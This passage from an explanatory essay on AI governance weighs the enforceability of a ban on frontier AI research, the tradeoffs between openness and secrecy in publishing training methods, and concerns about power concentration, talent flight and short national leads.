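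Whistleblowers could help, since it is hard to run a large project without anyone talking. Scher suggests offering them large rewards and giving their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A ban would also reduce research because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a tenfold efficiency gain that now takes 2.1 years would take at least 21. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, since people would drop their least promising projects first as their resources shrank. Scher calls the guess speculative, but it shows how a ban could be worth having even if inspectors missed many violations.

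Better AI systems would make a ban harder to enforce. A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving no researchers to interview or recruit as informants. A ban that might work this year could be unenforceable later, which is why MIRI's researchers want governments to act soon. A sceptic could use the same point to argue that it is already too late for a ban to be worthwhile.

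The most effective measures are also the easiest to abuse. A government with the power to search researchers' computers and monitor their jobs could use it against political opponents or foreign competitors. Scher acknowledges the danger and proposes safeguards, such as warrants approved by an international judge. Governments also have to be willing to use their powers. The treaty against chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever demanded one.

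### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Before the current proposals, Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing code and methods is probably good in the short and medium term because it speeds up progress and spreads the benefits. But he worried that, just before AI becomes extremely powerful, openness would give every laboratory the same methods and keep the race close, so a leader that paused to make its system safe might be overtaken. A secret advantage would give the leader time for that work.

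But a company could instead spend its lead on selling products or pulling further ahead, and outsiders would find it harder to tell. Bostrom also saw that openness makes it less likely that one group will end up with all the power. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was more clearly good.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing scientific research helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it can spread. Computer security experts usually favour disclosing a software flaw, because the maker can fix it and send the fix to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warned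 AI researchers against simply copying that norm, since many harms from AI have no such fix.

A more efficient training method fits the security model badly, because it isn't a flaw that anyone can patch. Publishing the method doesn't directly protect defenders against a rival who uses it to train a dangerous model, but it helps them indirectly, since universities and small security companies can then build better models of their own. The effect of secrecy also depends on the attacker. A rival state will probably find the method anyway and has the chips to use it, so withholding a paper hurts defenders more than it hurts that state. Secrecy may matter more against a weaker group that could never have found the method, provided the group has enough chips to benefit from it.

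### Safety research, power and talent

Critics also object that secrecy would harm AI safety research. Outsiders cannot look for dangers in a training process they know nothing about. Supporters can reply that governments could exempt safety work and give trusted researchers access to secret methods. But the line between safety and capability is often unclear. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF to make AI systems do what people want, and companies then used it to turn language models into successful products. An official who had to classify it in 2017 could reasonably have called it safety or capability research. The draft agreement restricts methods that make general AI significantly more capable, so its technical body would constantly face this problem.

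Secrecy could also concentrate power. If the best methods are secret, the people who know them gain an advantage over everyone else, and the officials who decide what stays secret gain power over the companies. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent system. This is a reasonable defence of their own proposal, which would stop everybody, but not of a nonproliferation regime that lets a few leading laboratories carry on in secret, because that would protect the concentration of power they are worried about.

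If one country restricts research, its scientists can move to another, and foreign researchers may stop coming. American laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers. A worldwide agreement would leave researchers with fewer places to go, but governments would have to persuade nearly every country with a capable AI industry to join.

### If leads are short anyway

Rivals may also find the same methods on their own, in which case secrecy delays them only a little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the broader claim that technical leads in AI last only months. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, using figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. The index measured performance by votes on a public website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The votes don't measure how many months one country trails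 the other, and two models can please users equally well while one is much better at a dangerous task. But the estimate that China lags by six or seven months also suggests that American leads are short.

The article argues against sacrificing safety rules for speed, because the increase in risk would be permanent while the lead would be gone within the year. The same reasoning counts against burdensome secrecy if leads are short because several laboratories keep making the same discoveries. But if leads are short because methods leak or companies publish them, stricter secrecy could make them longer.

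A government that can't tell which explanation is right could start with measures that are useful in both cases. It could require the leading developers to test new models for dangerous capabilities and to warn officials when they find one. This makes use of even a six-month lead, and it doesn't restrict research or depend on keeping a method secret. But it only gives warning, and a government with no defence against a capability the tests reveal will still have to decide whether to restrict the methods that produced it.
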